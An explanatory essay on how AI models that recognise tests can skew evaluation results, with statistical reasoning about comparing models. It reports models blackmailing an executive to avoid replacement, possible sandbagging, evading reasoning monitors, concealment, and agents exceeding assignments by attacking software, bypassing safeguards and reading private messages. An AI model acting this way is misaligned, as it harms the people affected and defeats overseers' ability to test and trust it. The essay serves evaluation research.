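Most people who talked to Claude that week were not testing it. In an evaluation, a model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an oddly convenient temptation or a company with no history. If it then behaves differently, its test results will not match its behaviour in use.

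In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic had models handle email for a fictional company. The models learned that the company was about to replace them and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested.

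The gap is large, but it isn't a clean measure of the conclusion's effect, because each run reached its own conclusion instead of being assigned one. Reasoning that happened to dwell on the company's welfare might have led both to "this is a test" and to a refusal, without the first causing the second.

Tim Hua, Andrew Qin and colleagues had more control in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), because they trained a model to behave differently when tested. It learned to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often during evaluations than in ordinary use. They also taught it that a certain cue always meant a test. Then they steered its activations away from the representation of being tested, using a direction taken from the model before this training. The steered model wrote code as it would in ordinary use, even with the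 cue present. So recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, and an evaluator with access to the activations can sometimes undo the change. The experiment doesn't show how often the tendency arises in models not trained to have it.

Commercial models show signs of recognising tests. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, which makes the remaining signs harder to count. A model may also respond to the features of a test without writing anything about it.

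Recognizing a test could also affect a model's measured ability. Outside evaluators disagreed about how far GPT-6.2 Astra had progressed on biological tasks. One group found large improvements, another found a mixture of gains and losses, and two experts thought its ideas were weak. Thezvi suspects sandbagging, meaning that the model did worse on a test than it could have. That is possible, but results on tests of different skills often differ for ordinary reasons. The case for sandbagging would be more convincing if the model answered the same questions better once the signs of a test had been removed.

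A model that behaves differently in tests can still have a perfectly stable disposition. Let $r$ be the probability that the model treats a context as a test, and suppose that it shows some unwanted behaviour at a rate $p_T$ when it does and $p_U$ when it doesn't. Its overall rate is

$$p = r\,p_T + (1-r)\,p_U$$

Suppose $p_T$ is 2% and $p_U$ is 20%, and neither ever changes. The table shows what an observer would find.

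| Setting | Chance of treating it as a test | Rate of unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evaluation | 90% | 3.8% |
| More realistic evaluation | 50% | 11.0% |
| Real use | 5% | 19.1% |

The ordinary evaluation does measure how the model behaves in contexts that mostly look like tests. The 3.8% figure is misleading only when someone takes it as a forecast for real use. More runs would make that forecast look more precise without making it more accurate.

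An evaluator who could estimate $r$ might correct for this. The rate rises by 7.2 percentage points as $r$ falls from 90% to 50%, and extending the same line to $r$ = 5% gives a rate of 19.1%. But $r$ is hard to measure, and the two rates may depend on the task, so making tests as realistic as possible or sampling from real use is better.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, since developers who can see such behaviour would probably also notice something worse. If future models showed much less of this behaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of observed misbehaviour could mean that $p_U$ has fallen or that $r$ has risen, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

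### Two models in the same simulation

Comparing models under the same conditions avoids some of these difficulties, because whatever is artificial about a simulation is the same for all of them. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported comparing a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had a legitimate assignment in a fully simulated environment, and the institute recorded how often they went beyond that assignment and compromised other people's software. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%.

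With the same environment for both, the models themselves are the natural explanation for a gap of that size. But these are rates of completed attacks, and a completed attack takes both a tendency to attempt it and the ability to carry it out:

| Invented explanation | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tendency, unequal ability | Attempts in 30% of runs, completes 97% of attempts | Attempts in 30% of runs, completes 21% of attempts |
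| Unequal tendency, equal ability | Attempts in 32% of runs, completes 90% of attempts | Attempts in 7% of runs, completes 90% of attempts |

Both rows give roughly the reported rates. In the first, Astra is no more inclined than Sol to exceed its instructions, but is better at doing so. A company deciding whether to give either model access to its systems would need to know which explanation is right, because under the first, Sol is safer only because it is less capable. Counting unsuccessful attempts would help to choose between them.

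Sol may also have identified the simulation as a test more often than Astra did. If so, the gap between them would shrink or even reverse in real use.

The institute had also switched off OpenAI's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests related to hacking, so the figures don't describe the product that customers use. Such conditions can greatly affect what agents do. In earlier evaluations by the institute, agents acted against real targets on the internet. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found this unsurprising because the institute had deliberately provided internet access and disabled the classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for most of the incidents and Sol for a few, but these counts are weak evidence of the models' tendencies without the number of runs for each.

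The order was reversed in another simulation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. The flagged actions included bypassing a safeguard on a live system and using a credential to read private messages. Astra appeared better behaved overall, but it drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

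The institute's figures alone would make Astra seem more likely than Sol to exceed its authority, while the other simulation alone would make it seem less likely. Both comparisons can be accurate, since Astra may overstep more often than Sol when an assignment involves attacking computer systems and less often in routine office work. The two models would then have different if-then profiles.

To support a claim about a general trait, evaluators would have to compare the models in many settings and check that the difference is usually in the same direction. More runs in one setting would not show this, just as more runs with one prompt wording would not show how the models respond to other wordings.
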